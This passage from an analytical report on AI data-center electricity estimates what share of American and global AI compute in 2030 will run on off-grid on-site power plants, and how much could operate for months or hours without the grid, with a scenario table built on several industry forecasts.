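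The grid could also supply more than Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate that the American grid could free up 76 GW of capacity if data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, with the cuts made at times of peak demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible data centers could unlock tens of gigawatts but doubt that contracts and regulations will change quickly enough. If they do change quickly enough, many developers would have less reason to build their own plants.

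Forecasts of the total have also risen quickly. An earlier one, reported by Modern Power Systems, was that American AI power would grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. In July 2026, Ostrovsky projected 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continued. Even that may be low, because the United States probably already has about 36 GW of AI capacity and would pass 100 GW in 2028 at the past year's growth rate.

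The equipment on order also fits poorly with a total of 100 GW. If most of it went to American campuses and worked, on-site plants would carry more than half of the country's AI load by 2030. More likely, the total will be larger, some orders will fail, or both.

For the calculation below, campuses that start on their own power make up a third of American AI capacity in 2030. A fifth would be a reasonable low value and a half a reasonable high one. The 22 to 32 GW from DiChristopher and Staines would be 22 to 32 percent of Ostrovsky's 100 GW, and SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply about 40 percent of a much larger total. The survey by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells, also gave about a third, but it deserves little weight because it covered companies' expectations rather than their orders and counted data centers rather than their power.

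### How many will have connected?

A third of American capacity is about 24 percent of the world's, if the United States still has 72 percent of AI compute and on-site power remains negligible elsewhere. The table shows how much of the world's AI capacity would have no grid connection at the end of 2030, and how much could run for months without the grid. The last two columns make different assumptions about how many grid-connected campuses still have a power plant that can carry their full load.

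| On-site campuses connected by end of 2030 | No grid connection | Could run for months, if 1 in 4 connected campuses can | Could run for months, if 3 in 4 can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| 80% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 95% | 1% | 7% | 18% |

All these shares fall by 40 percent if on-site campuses start out as a fifth of American capacity, and rise by 50 percent if they start out as half.

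The off-grid share depends almost entirely on how many campuses connect to the grid, but the share that could run for months without the grid depends much more on whether connected campuses keep plants large enough to power their chips. If three in four do, that share stays around 20 percent whether a quarter of the campuses connect or nearly all of them. It could be as low as 7 percent if operators move the generators away or install more chips than the plants can power.

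The 80 percent row matches what developers told Schneider Electric in March, and the 95 percent row is closer to Epoch AI's expectation that almost every such campus will connect at some point. But both rows describe how many campuses eventually connect, and many may not have done so by 2030. In SemiAnalysis's forecast, about three quarters of the on-site capacity added from 2028 through 2030 would be less than two years old at the end of 2030. Because a connection takes two to five years, most of those campuses would still be running on their own. If the buildout comes that late, the first two rows are more realistic for 2030, even if nearly all the campuses connect later. The off-grid share could peak around 2030 and fall in the following decade.

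By contrast, the share that can run for at least a few hours may fall from today's estimated 68 percent. Grid-connected data centers increasingly lack backup generators, and they would still make up most of the world's AI capacity in 2030. If half of that grid-connected capacity had full backup, about 62 percent of all AI compute could get through a short outage, including the campuses with their own power plants. If only a quarter did, the figure would be 43 percent.
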